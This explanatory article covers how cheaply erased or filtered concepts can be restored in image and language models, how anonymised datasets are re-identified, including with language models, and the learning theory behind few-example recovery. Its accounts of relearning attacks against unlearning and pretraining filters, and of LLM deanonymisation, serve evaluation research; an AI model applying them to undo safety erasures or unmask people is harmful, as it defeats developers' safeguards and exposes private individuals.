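# How few examples a model needs to reconstruct an erased or withheld concept

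## Erasing, withholding and reconstructing a concept

Concept removal means making a generative AI model unable to produce a particular kind of content while leaving its other abilities alone. A concept can be an object such as an airplane, a painter's style, a single fact or a whole subject such as medicine. Developers can erase a concept by changing a model that has already learned it, or withhold it by filtering examples of it out of the data before training. Either way, people can often restore the concept, sometimes with a handful of pictures or less than a day of computation on one processor. The relearning cost is the number of examples or tokens, or the amount of computation or money, needed to restore a concept to a stated level.

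### How the models learn

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, a model that erasure researchers often use. An encoder first compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z. The training program picks a random step t, mixes a matching amount of random noise ε into the latent, and has the network guess that noise from the spoiled latent z_t and the picture's caption y. The error is the squared distance between the real noise and the guess:

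‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

Training adjusts the network's weights, millions or billions of numbers written θ, to reduce this error on average. The caption enters through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture use the words most relevant to it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise the network predicts, guided by a new caption. Newer generators such as Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) use flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between picture and noise. The two methods are similar. In the notation of *MiniDog* (2026), both train on a weighted sum of a clean latent and random noise, but they differ in the mixing proportions and in what the network predicts.

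A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. Nobody decides which weights store which facts. What the model learns about medicine is spread across weights that it also uses for cooking and law, so there is no separate set of medical weights to delete.

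Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images. It is cheap because most of the money has already been spent on pre-training. The full training of *Z-Image* cost about $628,000 (314,000 processor-hours), and only $48,000 of that was spent after pre-training.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, further reduces the resources needed for training by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. W₀ is one of the model's frozen tables of weights, B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀, r is the length of their short side, and α sets how strongly the add-on counts. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, the two thin tables hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Over a whole model, the number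 of trained weights can fall by a factor of 10,000, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), which also reports that people had already made hundreds of thousands of these add-ons for language and diffusion models. An add-on is a small file, so one person can train a concept into a model and others can load the add-on.

### Why developers erase or withhold

An erased concept is one that a model learned in training and its developer later tried to remove by changing the model. For language models, this is usually called unlearning. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common approach for image generators, which is to fine-tune the cross-attention layers. Some methods tie the unwanted word to a substitute, so that a request for a griffin might produce a lion. Others push the output away from the griffin without specifying a replacement.

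Weng and colleagues point out that the alternative, retraining on clean data, is expensive and often makes the pictures worse. The need to remove data can also arise after a model has been trained. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, note that retraining a large model for every such request is infeasible. They also distinguish two things that the word "unlearning" tends to blur, stopping the model from producing the content, which they call behavioural suppression, and removing the content's influence on the weights. A generator that has only been stopped from drawing griffins on request may still hold all the information it needs to draw them.

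A withheld concept is one the developer tries to keep out of training. Developers withhold concepts for some of the same reasons they erase them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists copyright, privacy and dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes how filtering has become the preferred safeguard in biology. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and those of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The drawback is that a developer must decide what to withhold before training, and changing that decision requires another training run. In both erasing and withholding, the developer separates a forget domain, the subject matter to remove, from a retain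 domain, everything the model should keep.

The difficulty of reconstructing a concept matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, than for closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, gives users access only through an app or a programming interface, and can add filters that block requests and outputs. Users of an open-weight model can switch such filters off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this trivial and puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A protection therefore has to be in the weights to survive a download, and erasure and withholding are two ways to put it there.

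### Ways back

The simplest way to try to recover an erased concept is to ask for it. Weng and colleagues used three methods to erase ordinary objects, such as airplanes, from Stable Diffusion. Before erasure, a plain request produced the object in 96.1% of images. Afterwards, it did so in 15.0% to 26.5% of images, depending on the method.

A user can also put examples into the prompt. In what is called in-context learning, the model picks up the pattern for that one task without changing its weights. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that this could weaken data filtering in protein models that look up related sequences as they run.

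A user can also have a computer search for an input that triggers the concept, which may be an odd string of words or a learned vector that takes the place of a word (textual inversion). In the test by Weng and colleagues, prompts found by search raised the success rate against the weakest method from 26.5% to 66.7%, but did not raise it against a method trained to withstand such prompts. With full access to the weights, learned vectors and "inverted latents" brought the object back in over 90% of images for methods without that training. Inverted latents are noise patterns that a program computes backwards from a real picture. The result for them is weaker evidence than it appears, because a pattern made from a photograph of an airplane already contains a good deal of information about the airplane.

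Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can recover a concept when lighter interventions fail. In one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), only retraining brought back the unlearned material; lighter interventions, including coarsely rounding the weights, did not. A model that passes every prompt-based test can therefore still fail the first fine-tuning test. Passing the prompt-based tests may be enough for a closed model, since outsiders can mostly only send prompts. However, they can run their search on an open model of the same design and use the result on the closed one, which is how Weng and colleagues simulated an attacker without access to the weights.

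### Counting the cost

Researchers count in whatever unit suits their experiment: examples, tokens, training steps, computation, money, or queries (attempts on the model). For example, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

These units do not convert into one another. A training step adjusts the weights once, after one batch of examples, and a batch can be any size. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues on a language model that regained a filtered subject within 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which is about 30,500 tokens a step. In their own protein experiments, a step covered 262,144 tokens, more than eight times as many. The tokens also differ, since O'Brien's are fragments of words and Maiwald's are amino acids.

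Computation is a better common measure, but it is still incomplete. The 3-billion-weight model that Maiwald and colleagues trained does 4.1 times as much arithmetic per token as their 650-million-weight one, so they report arithmetic operations instead of tokens. In the case that took the most computation, the larger model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion operations. That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The figure is a range because they tested the model only at intervals. It also excludes the work of finding the right data. That omission is reasonable for proteins in public databases, but would be much less so for material that is hard to get.

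Even when results use the same unit, the number depends on how good the attack is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same attack with several optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, and another optimiser wrecked every model it was used on. Neither result shows what the models still held. The choice of data also mattered, since indirect substitutes for the forgotten text recovered far less than the text itself. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents an erasure method designed to slow relearning, but on Stable Diffusion its advantage disappeared when the relearner used Adam, a very common optimiser. A published relearning figure is best read as an upper limit, because a more skilful attacker might need less.

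### Two yardsticks

Judging whether a concept has been recovered requires a reference level of performance. Maiwald and colleagues count performance as recovered when the filtered model does as well as the unfiltered reference, a model of the same size trained on all the data. For an erased concept, the original model from before the erasure can serve as the reference. A study that aims to recover half the lost performance will report needing fewer examples than one that aims to recover all of it. The starting point also matters, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) treats gains as hard to interpret when the models begin from different accuracies.

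Testing whether erasure left anything behind requires a comparison with a model of the same kind that never saw the concept, because recovery alone does not show it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) builds this comparison into its definition of success, which is that an unlearned model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the data.

Suppose a developer erases the velk, an invented six-legged blue fox, from an image generator. A tester then fine-tunes the generator on pictures of velks until nine in ten requests for a velk produce one, which takes 10 pictures. A generator of the same design that never saw a velk needs 12. Anything the erasure left behind therefore saved only two pictures, and a luckier choice of pictures might explain that difference. The tester needed so few pictures mostly because velks are easy to teach to a model that already has the concepts of foxes,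 legs and the colour blue. If the generator that never saw a velk had needed 400 pictures, the same result of 10 would be strong evidence that the erased generator still had the concept. The fine-tuning would then usually be called elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, whereas in the original example it is nearly all teaching, which gives the model an ability it lacks.

Which comparison matters depends on what the developer is worried about. If the developer wants to keep pictures of velks out of circulation, 10 images is a low barrier, however many the never-trained generator needs. If the developer has promised the velk's creator that the drawings are no longer in the model, the relevant number is 12.

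In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) removed one class at a time from an image classifier with 100 classes, then rebuilt that class from five real images. After rebuilding, a classifier that had never seen the class recognised 39.6% of its test images on average, compared with 41.1% for one that had unlearned it by a method called SalUn. A classifier that had unlearned the class by another method, Bad Teacher, reached 88.3%, so the class had plainly survived. SalUn erased classes less thoroughly on a different collection with 200 classes, where it reached 57.8%, compared with 4.2% for the never-trained classifier.

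Another version used no pictures. The program generated random points in the classifier's internal space, selected those that produced the least confident predictions, and labelled them as the missing class. On the 100-class collection, the classifier that had never been trained on that class then recognised 46.7% of it, but its accuracy on the other classes fell by nearly eight points. So a model can need zero examples to reconstruct a class even when it has no residue of it.

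Resistance to relearning is evidence of erasure only if the model still performs well in the retain domain, because general damage can also make a model hard to teach. Mandal and Gottwald gave small image generators 20 images and 50 training steps, then divided each unlearned model's recovery by that of a model never trained on the concept. For a category of faces the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53, which suggests that some of the concept remained. For the handwritten digit 1 it was between 0 and 0.32, so the unlearned models were harder to teach than a model that had never been trained on the digit. These are single runs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, and the zero should be ignored because the erasure had ruined that model and its pictures were no longer recognisable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that language models with severe general damage also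 regained little, because their behaviour had already collapsed.

When working language models with erased material have been compared with models never trained on it, the erased models have tended to relearn it more easily. In a test in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model retrained without the material resisted relearning better than the unlearned models, including the one made with the paper's own method. But such a reference model requires a whole new training run, and Mandal and Gottwald did not train one for their largest generator because of the expense. When a concept is withheld by filtering the training data, the filtered model is itself the never-trained one, to the extent that the filter worked, and the extra training run is needed for the unfiltered reference.

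## How few facts identify a person in a dataset

Ten pictures can be enough to restore a concept, and research in privacy statistics has found that two to fifteen facts about a person are often enough to find that person's record in a dataset without names. It is easier to see why so few facts are enough here than in a neural network, because anyone can count the people in a dataset.

### A postcode, a birth date and a sex

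In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data that had no names. She took his ZIP code, date of birth and sex from a public voter register and searched the hospital data for a record that matched all three.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of Americans. Her voter list covered 54,805 voters in five ZIP codes. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years make 365,000 combinations, so most of the voters could have a combination to themselves. The share of Americans who are unique falls to 53% when the town replaces the ZIP code, and to 18% when the county does, according to the *Identifiability Project* page of her research group, the Data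 Privacy Lab.

The 87% may be too high. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation on the 2000 census and got 63%. A rough estimate by a reader, in the comments on the blog of the mathematician Cook, comes out close to Golle's figure. Two sexes and 365 birthdays over a 78-year life make 56,940 combinations, and an average ZIP code has about 25,000 residents. The chance that none of the other 24,999 shares a given person's combination is

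(1 − 1/56,940)^24,999 ≈ 64%

This treats all birth dates as equally likely and all ZIP codes as equally populous, so the close agreement is partly luck. By either figure, three facts that people often write on forms uniquely identify most people in the country.

When the published data are only a sample, a record that matches one person might fit somebody outside the sample just as well, so some statisticians objected that a match proves little. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) responded by modelling the whole population. They used the sample to estimate how common each value is and which values go together, and from that the probability p that a random person has a given combination of values. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has that combination is (1 − p)^(n−1).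 They tested the method on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. Using only 1% of the records, they estimated the share of unique people with an average error of about four percentage points.

For Weld, the model estimates a 58% chance that his three facts were unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. The second number is higher because, if one other man had matched, a guess between the two would still have been right half the time. If the hospital data had also included his number of children (five), her chance of being right would have been 99.8%. The model estimates that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract gives that figure for all Americans, but the calculation covers only Massachusetts.

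### Counting in bits

Unlike demographic facts, which stay the same for years, a phone's record grows with every call. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, describe the best-known result of this kind, which de Montjoye and other colleagues published in 2013. Four points, each a place and time where a person had been, singled out 95% of the people in a set of 1.5 million mobile phone traces. Unicity is the share of people in a dataset who are singled out by a given number of facts drawn at random from their own records, so unicity with four points was 0.95 in this dataset.

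Four seems very few for 1.5 million people, but the arithmetic is ordinary. A bit is the amount of information that halves a list of candidates. To get from 1.5 million candidates to one takes log2(1,500,000) halvings, or about 20.5 bits, so each of four points has to supply about 5.1 bits. A fact worth 5.1 bits is true of one person in 35. More generally, if each fact carries b bits and the facts are independent of one another, the number of other people in a population of N who still match after k facts is about

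N × 2^(−kb)

At 5.1 bits per point, one other person still matches on average, which is too many for a unicity of 0.95. To reach 0.95, the average number of other matches has to fall to about 0.05, so each point needs about 6.2 bits, meaning it is true of one person in 74.

| Points known | Others who still match, at 5.1 bits a point | Others who still match, at 6.2 bits a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,000 | 20,000 |
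| 2 | 1,200 | 280 |
| 3 | 35 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 |

One in 74 is still an undemanding fact. Few neighbourhoods hold that large a share of a country's phone users at any given hour.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that film ratings can be even more informative. Netflix had published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Singling out one subscriber among that many takes about 19 bits of information. Their program compared a few known ratings with every record and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It reported a match only when the best record scored well above the second best.

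Two ratings, with dates correct to within three days, were enough to identify 68% of subscribers. They reduced the information still needed to identify a subscriber from 19 bits to about 3, a reduction of roughly 8 bits per rating. With eight ratings, the program could identify 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Without dates, it could identify 84% if six of the eight ratings were correct and the films were outside the 500 most popular.

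They also proved a general bound. Suppose that a wrong record agrees with a randomly chosen fact about the target with probability at most q. After m facts, the expected number of wrong records still in play is at most N × q^m. To push this below a small number ε, an observer needs

m ≥ log(N/ε) / log(1/q)

Even if each fact matched half of the wrong records, 26 facts would be enough to identify a person in the Netflix data at ε = 0.01. For a dataset ten times as large, 29 would be enough, because the number of facts grows with the logarithm of the population. A bound of the same form appears in the theory of learning from examples. The proof only rules out records that differ substantially from the target, so a near-duplicate could remain a candidate. This hardly matters in the Netflix data, because most subscribers had no near-duplicate.

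### Facts that overlap

The formula N × 2^(−kb) assumes that each new fact rules out the same fraction of the remaining candidates as it would of the whole population, but real facts overlap. Somebody who was at a certain office at ten on Tuesday was probably there at ten on Wednesday too. If the Wednesday sighting fits one person in 35 overall, but half of those who were there on Tuesday, it adds 1 bit of information instead of 5.1. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that films' audiences overlap too, so the information from each film can't simply be added up.

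Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied the movements of 100,000 phone users over 75 days. The publisher had concealed the city and the dates, but they identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the density of the traces with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They recovered the dates by matching unusually quiet weekdays to public holidays. Unicity, the share of users who can be singled out from a given number of known points, was about 0.13 with one point, 0.97 with two, and practically 1 with three or more.

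The formula can roughly convert these figures into bits. A unicity of 0.13 corresponds to an average of about two other matches per person, so the first point supplied nearly 16 of the 16.6 bits needed to identify one person among 100,000. An equally informative second point would have left about 4 people in 100,000 without a unique match. The actual second point left about 3,000, so it supplied only about 6 bits. Crowded places account for part of the shortfall, and people who live or travel together probably account for much of the rest.

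Facts identify fewer people when they have no time attached. Mishra and colleagues took each user's most frequent night-time location as home and the most frequent daytime one as work. This pair was unique for 68% of users, and adding a third regular location raised that share to 91%. Two sightings with known times singled out 97%.

Farzanehfar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating how people move. Their simulations overestimated unicity when people visited places scattered at random across the country rather than places near one another, and also when every hour or every place was equally popular. In the real data, ten places accounted for more than 85% of an average person's activity. Such habits make people easier to recognise, but they also mean that the next sighting adds less information.

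### Larger crowds

People become only slightly harder to identify as a dataset grows from 100,000 people to a million. El Emam and colleagues had estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of the people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the effect of size on three months of call records from a million people, with places correct to about a square kilometre and times to the hour. Three points singled out 98% of people among 100,000 and 93% among a million. Four points still singled out 98% among a million.

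They also found why El Emam's method underestimated how easily people can be identified. It assumes that everybody is either unique or has exactly one double, and it always returns the lowest unicity that is mathematically possible. Using data on 200,000 of the million callers, it estimated unicity with two points at 0.30 for the full million, but the measured value was about 0.7.

For a country of 60 million, their simulation gives a unicity of 93% with four points. The lower bound they could prove, assuming that people move independently of one another, is only 22%, so the 93% depends on the simulation. At 20 million people, the simulated unicity ranged from 43% to 100% across 63 versions with different assumptions about how people behave. With five points, the lower bound at 60 million rises to 87%, so a high estimate relies much less on the simulation. One extra point makes so much difference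 because going from one million people to 60 million adds only 5.9 bits to the information needed to identify someone, and a point carries about that much.

People are harder to identify in some populations. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, found that four points singled out nearly 75% of them and that adding more points never raised the share above about 80%. Many people in Shenzhen rarely made calls, which left few records to identify them by.

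Unicity also falls more slowly as the population grows than the simple formula implies. If three points fail to identify 2% of people among 100,000, they should fail for about 18% among a million, but Farzanehfar and colleagues measured 7%. The formula is off because it treats everyone as equally unusual. A night-shift worker in a remote village may stay unique in a population of any size, while a commuter between two large suburbs soon shares the same three points with someone else.

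Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give a formula that forecasts the share of people a technique will identify correctly. It has two parameters. One is entropy, the average number of bits that the known facts carry. The other, which they call tail complexity, describes how unevenly the facts divide people up. It is high when many people have rare combinations while others share common ones. For a technique that is right for 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the formula forecasts only about 21% in a group of 10,000. They tested such forecasts on 476 curves from real and synthetic data. When they extrapolated to groups ten times as large, the typical error was between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of technique.

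Faces and writing styles show how much the second parameter matters. Among 100 people, the two identify a person about equally well. Beyond a few hundred people, writing style soon becomes useless for all but the most distinctive authors. A single photograph, by contrast, would still pick out 62% of the world's 7.5 billion people. (The experiment behind that last figure had a million faces, so it is a long extrapolation.)

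The popular rule of thumb that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth, because 2^33 is more than the number of people alive, holds if the bits are spread evenly across people but can fail if they aren't. Rocher and colleagues calculate that facts carrying 40 bits on average would correctly identify 99% of the world's population when tail complexity is 0, but only 45% when it is 1. The average can be high because some people have far more bits than they need to be unique, while most others have too few.

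### From a unique record to a name

A record can be unique in a dataset without revealing whose it is. Mishra and colleagues could have followed individual users through a real city on real dates, but for ethical reasons they did not link any of them to an identity. Naming a person requires auxiliary information, which is whatever an observer already knows and can combine with the new facts. Sweeney used the voter register.

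Sweeney later repeated the exercise on volunteers who had made their DNA data public through the Personal Genome Project. Of 1,130 volunteers, about 579 had provided their ZIP code, date of birth and sex, and her team correctly or incorrectly named 241 of them, or 42% (Schneier, 2013, *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, if nicknames counted. The 42% is well below the 63% to 87% of Americans who have a unique combination of those three facts. A likely reason is that voter rolls and other public records do not list everyone, though the volunteers were also not a random sample.

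Narayanan and Shmatikov got their auxiliary information from the Internet Movie Database, where people review films publicly, often under their real names. They compared a few dozen of its users with the Netflix records and found two matches, which were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidates. One of the two had rated political and religious films on Netflix that he had not rated in public. Netflix could not have prevented the matches by deleting names, because the ratings themselves identified the users. The sample is too small to show how many reviewers could be found this way. A publisher cannot know in advance what outsiders know. Differential privacy, a formal standard for releasing data, was designed to address this problem.

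People who write online under a pseudonym were protected mainly by the work it took to identify them. An investigator had to read hundreds of posts, note details such as a city, a former employer and a dog, and then search for someone who matched. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used language models to do this work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026).

The researchers started with 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. They removed the names and links from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's match among about 89,000 candidates. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, and a similarity search picked the 100 closest candidates. Further models then chose one candidate, or none, and gave a confidence level. With the confidence threshold set so that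 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The similarity search alone found 4.4%, so at this level of accuracy most of the gain came from having models compare the candidates.

In another test, a model with web access named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who once linked their account to their real name are easier to find than people who are hiding, so the success rates are probably too high for a typical pseudonymous writer. This caveat applies less to the cost. A search that once took an investigator hours is now cheap enough to run on thousands of accounts.

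Reddit users are also easier to identify when they have mentioned more films. Lermen and colleagues split each user's film discussions into two halves and had the system match the halves among 9,781 candidates. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. That is far below the 99% achieved with eight ratings on Netflix, even though Netflix had many more candidates. Netflix records contain exact scores and dates, whereas a model had to guess from a Reddit user's tone how much they had liked a film.

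### Why the numbers are small

In all these cases the record already exists, and the facts only have to point to it. Four sightings of a person contain about 20 bits, which is enough to pick one trace out of 1.5 million, and that trace contains the rest of the person's recorded movements. Extra facts don't help if the record is missing. Netflix published the ratings of about an eighth of its subscribers, and no number of known ratings would have produced the history of one of the others. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested whether their program could detect a missing record by deleting a person's record and running the search again. With high probability, it reported no match.

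The facts also have to distinguish between the candidates. Fifty sightings of a woman at home at three in the morning identify her little better than one, because anyone who fits the first, such as her husband, probably fits the rest. The same is true of pictures of a velk. A generator that already has the concepts of foxes, legs and the colour blue has something like a list of candidates, but if all ten pictures show the animal in snow, they don't determine whether the snow is part of the concept.

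## How examples pick out a concept in theory

In learning theory, a concept is a rule that sorts cases into those that fit and those that don't, such as pictures of a velk and pictures of something else. A learning program starts with a list of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and each labelled example eliminates those that misclassify it. Finding a person in a dataset works the same way, with people as the candidates.

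### Random examples

The simplest program sees m random examples and then picks any hypothesis that fits them all. It might pick a bad one, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, shows how many examples make this unlikely. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the list H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits every example is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This chance is no greater than δ if

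m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 2^20 hypotheses (about a million), an error of at most 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.1, or 169 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses would add only seven examples, but halving the permitted error would double the total.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's bound for finding a Netflix subscriber has the same form, but 26 facts were enough in that case because a fact that eliminates half of the wrong records provides one bit of information. A hypothesis that is wrong on 10% of cases is consistent with 90% of random examples, so each example provides only about 0.15 bits toward ruling it out.

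The bound assumes that the true rule is on the list and that the examples come from the same source as the later tests. It is also pessimistic, because it allows for the hardest possible concept, the least helpful source of examples, and a program that always picks the worst hypothesis that still fits. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) make the same criticism of a related family of bounds in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*.

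The bound is far too loose to be useful for neural networks. A LoRA add-on with 65,536 trained numbers of 16 bits each has 2^1,048,576 possible settings. If every setting is a hypothesis, the bound is 7.3 million examples, but Dehghani and colleagues rebuilt a missing class in an image classifier from five pictures. Part of the gap exists because people do not choose their examples at random.

### Chosen examples

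Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples a helpful teacher needs. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that only this concept fits. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c)

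A teacher and a learner could cheat by agreeing on a code, so that a picture of a teapot means "the seventh concept on the list". Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the examples to teach the concept to every learner that picks a hypothesis consistent with them.

How quickly a learner can find a cut-off, such as the age at which a museum starts charging full price, depends on how the examples are chosen. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of choosing them. If the learner sees n visitors of random ages, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A learner who chooses which ages to ask about can halve the remaining range each time, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/2^n. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, the oldest age at the reduced price and the youngest at the full price.

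Rules that require several features at once are closer to the concepts that people erase. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives their teaching dimension as min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of yes/no features and r is the number that matter. Suppose there are ten features, and an animal is a velk if it is blue and has six legs. Four examples are enough. Two are velks that differ in every other feature (one is large and the other small, for instance), which shows that the other eight features don't matter. The other two are a red animal with six legs and a blue one with four, both labelled as not velks. With ten features, even the hardest rule of this kind takes only 11 examples. For random examples, Mohri calculates that 149 are enough to keep the error to 10% or less, with a 2% risk of failure.

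A helpful teacher can't always reduce the number of examples so much. Goldman and Kearns construct a class in which one concept covers every case and each of the others leaves out exactly one. To teach the concept that covers everything, the teacher has to show every case, because any case not shown might be the exception. If that concept is removed from the class, one example is enough to teach any of the others. How hard a concept is to teach therefore depends on the other concepts in its class, and a very simple concept can be the hardest to teach.

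Somebody who wants to restore an erased griffin is in much the same position as the teacher, since they know what a griffin looks like and can pick varied pictures. They may even need fewer examples than the teaching dimension. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classical theory assumes a learner that only eliminates hypotheses, while modern methods also have a rule for choosing among those that remain. A teacher does not have to eliminate hypotheses that the learner would never choose. But nobody can list a neural network's hypotheses, so nobody can work out the best four pictures in advance.

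### What the model already expects

The bound for random examples also treats every hypothesis alike, but a trained model does not. Haussler and colleagues give each hypothesis a prior probability, meaning its probability before any examples. A label that rules out all but a share s of the remaining probability conveys log2(1/s) bits. Singling out a concept with prior probability p takes log2(1/p) bits in total, or 2 bits when p is 1/4 and 10 bits when p is 1/1,024.

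If the program always picks the most probable hypothesis that fits, the bound for random examples changes in the same way, with ln(1/p) replacing ln\|H\|.

| Prior probability of the concept | Bits to single it out | Random examples (10% error, 5% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 169 |

The calculation no longer depends on the length of the list. A network with an enormous number of possible settings can still learn from a few examples if its earlier training has made the right settings fairly probable.

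An erasure that makes a concept a thousand times less probable adds only about ten bits to the evidence needed to restore it. The erasure would have to reduce the concept's probability to exactly zero to remove it permanently, because then no evidence could bring it back. Neural networks only roughly resemble this ideal learner, so the ten-bit figure is not a prediction for them, but it does show why an erasure can look drastic in tests and still take little evidence to undo.

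The number of examples needed to supply these bits depends on how much each one conveys. A yes/no label conveys at most one bit on average, as Haussler and colleagues show, but a particular label can convey much more. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and only one labels a certain picture "yes". A "yes" leaves one hypothesis and conveys 10 bits, while a "no" leaves 1,023 and conveys about 0.001 bits. Because "no" is much more likely, the average is only about 0.01 bits. A learner who doesn't know the answer does best with questions that split the probability in half, but a teacher who knows it can choose the example with the surprising label.

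People fine-tune generators on pictures or pages of text, which carry far more information than a yes or a no. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture takes up 24,576 bits before compression. Most of those bits record the background, the lighting and the position of the animal, which have nothing to do with the concept. But if just one bit in a thousand concerned the concept, the picture would supply about 25 bits, more than enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million. Even at one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters would carry 3,000 bits.

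### Elicitation and teaching in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the same arithmetic to measure how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Their method, prequential coding, can be described as one person, Alice, sending a message to another, Bob. They have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, using a code in which an answer that the model gives probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. Later answers take fewer bits as the model improves.

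The excess description length, or EDL, is the length of Alice's whole message minus the length it would have had if she had used the finished model from the start:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer y_i to question x_i, using the model trained on the previous i − 1 examples. L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss per answer on new questions, and n is the number of examples. If the answers are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero.

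Suppose two models answer yes/no questions about heraldry no better than a coin flip, so Alice needs one bit to send each answer. With the first model, this drops to 0.1 bits after a single example and stays there, so she sends 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits over 100 examples. With the finished model, she would have sent 10 bits, so the EDL is 0.9 bits. With the second model, the number of bits per answer falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 over the same 100 examples, so Alice sends about 55 bits and the EDL is about 45. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second, a case of teaching, absorbed 50 times as much information as the first, a case of elicitation.

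The EDL per example also changes differently in elicitation and teaching as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls from the start, because nearly all the improvement comes from the first few examples. In teaching it can rise at first, while the model is still learning the parts it needs, and fall once it has learned them. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the required answer format can distort the curve, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only when the method stays the same.

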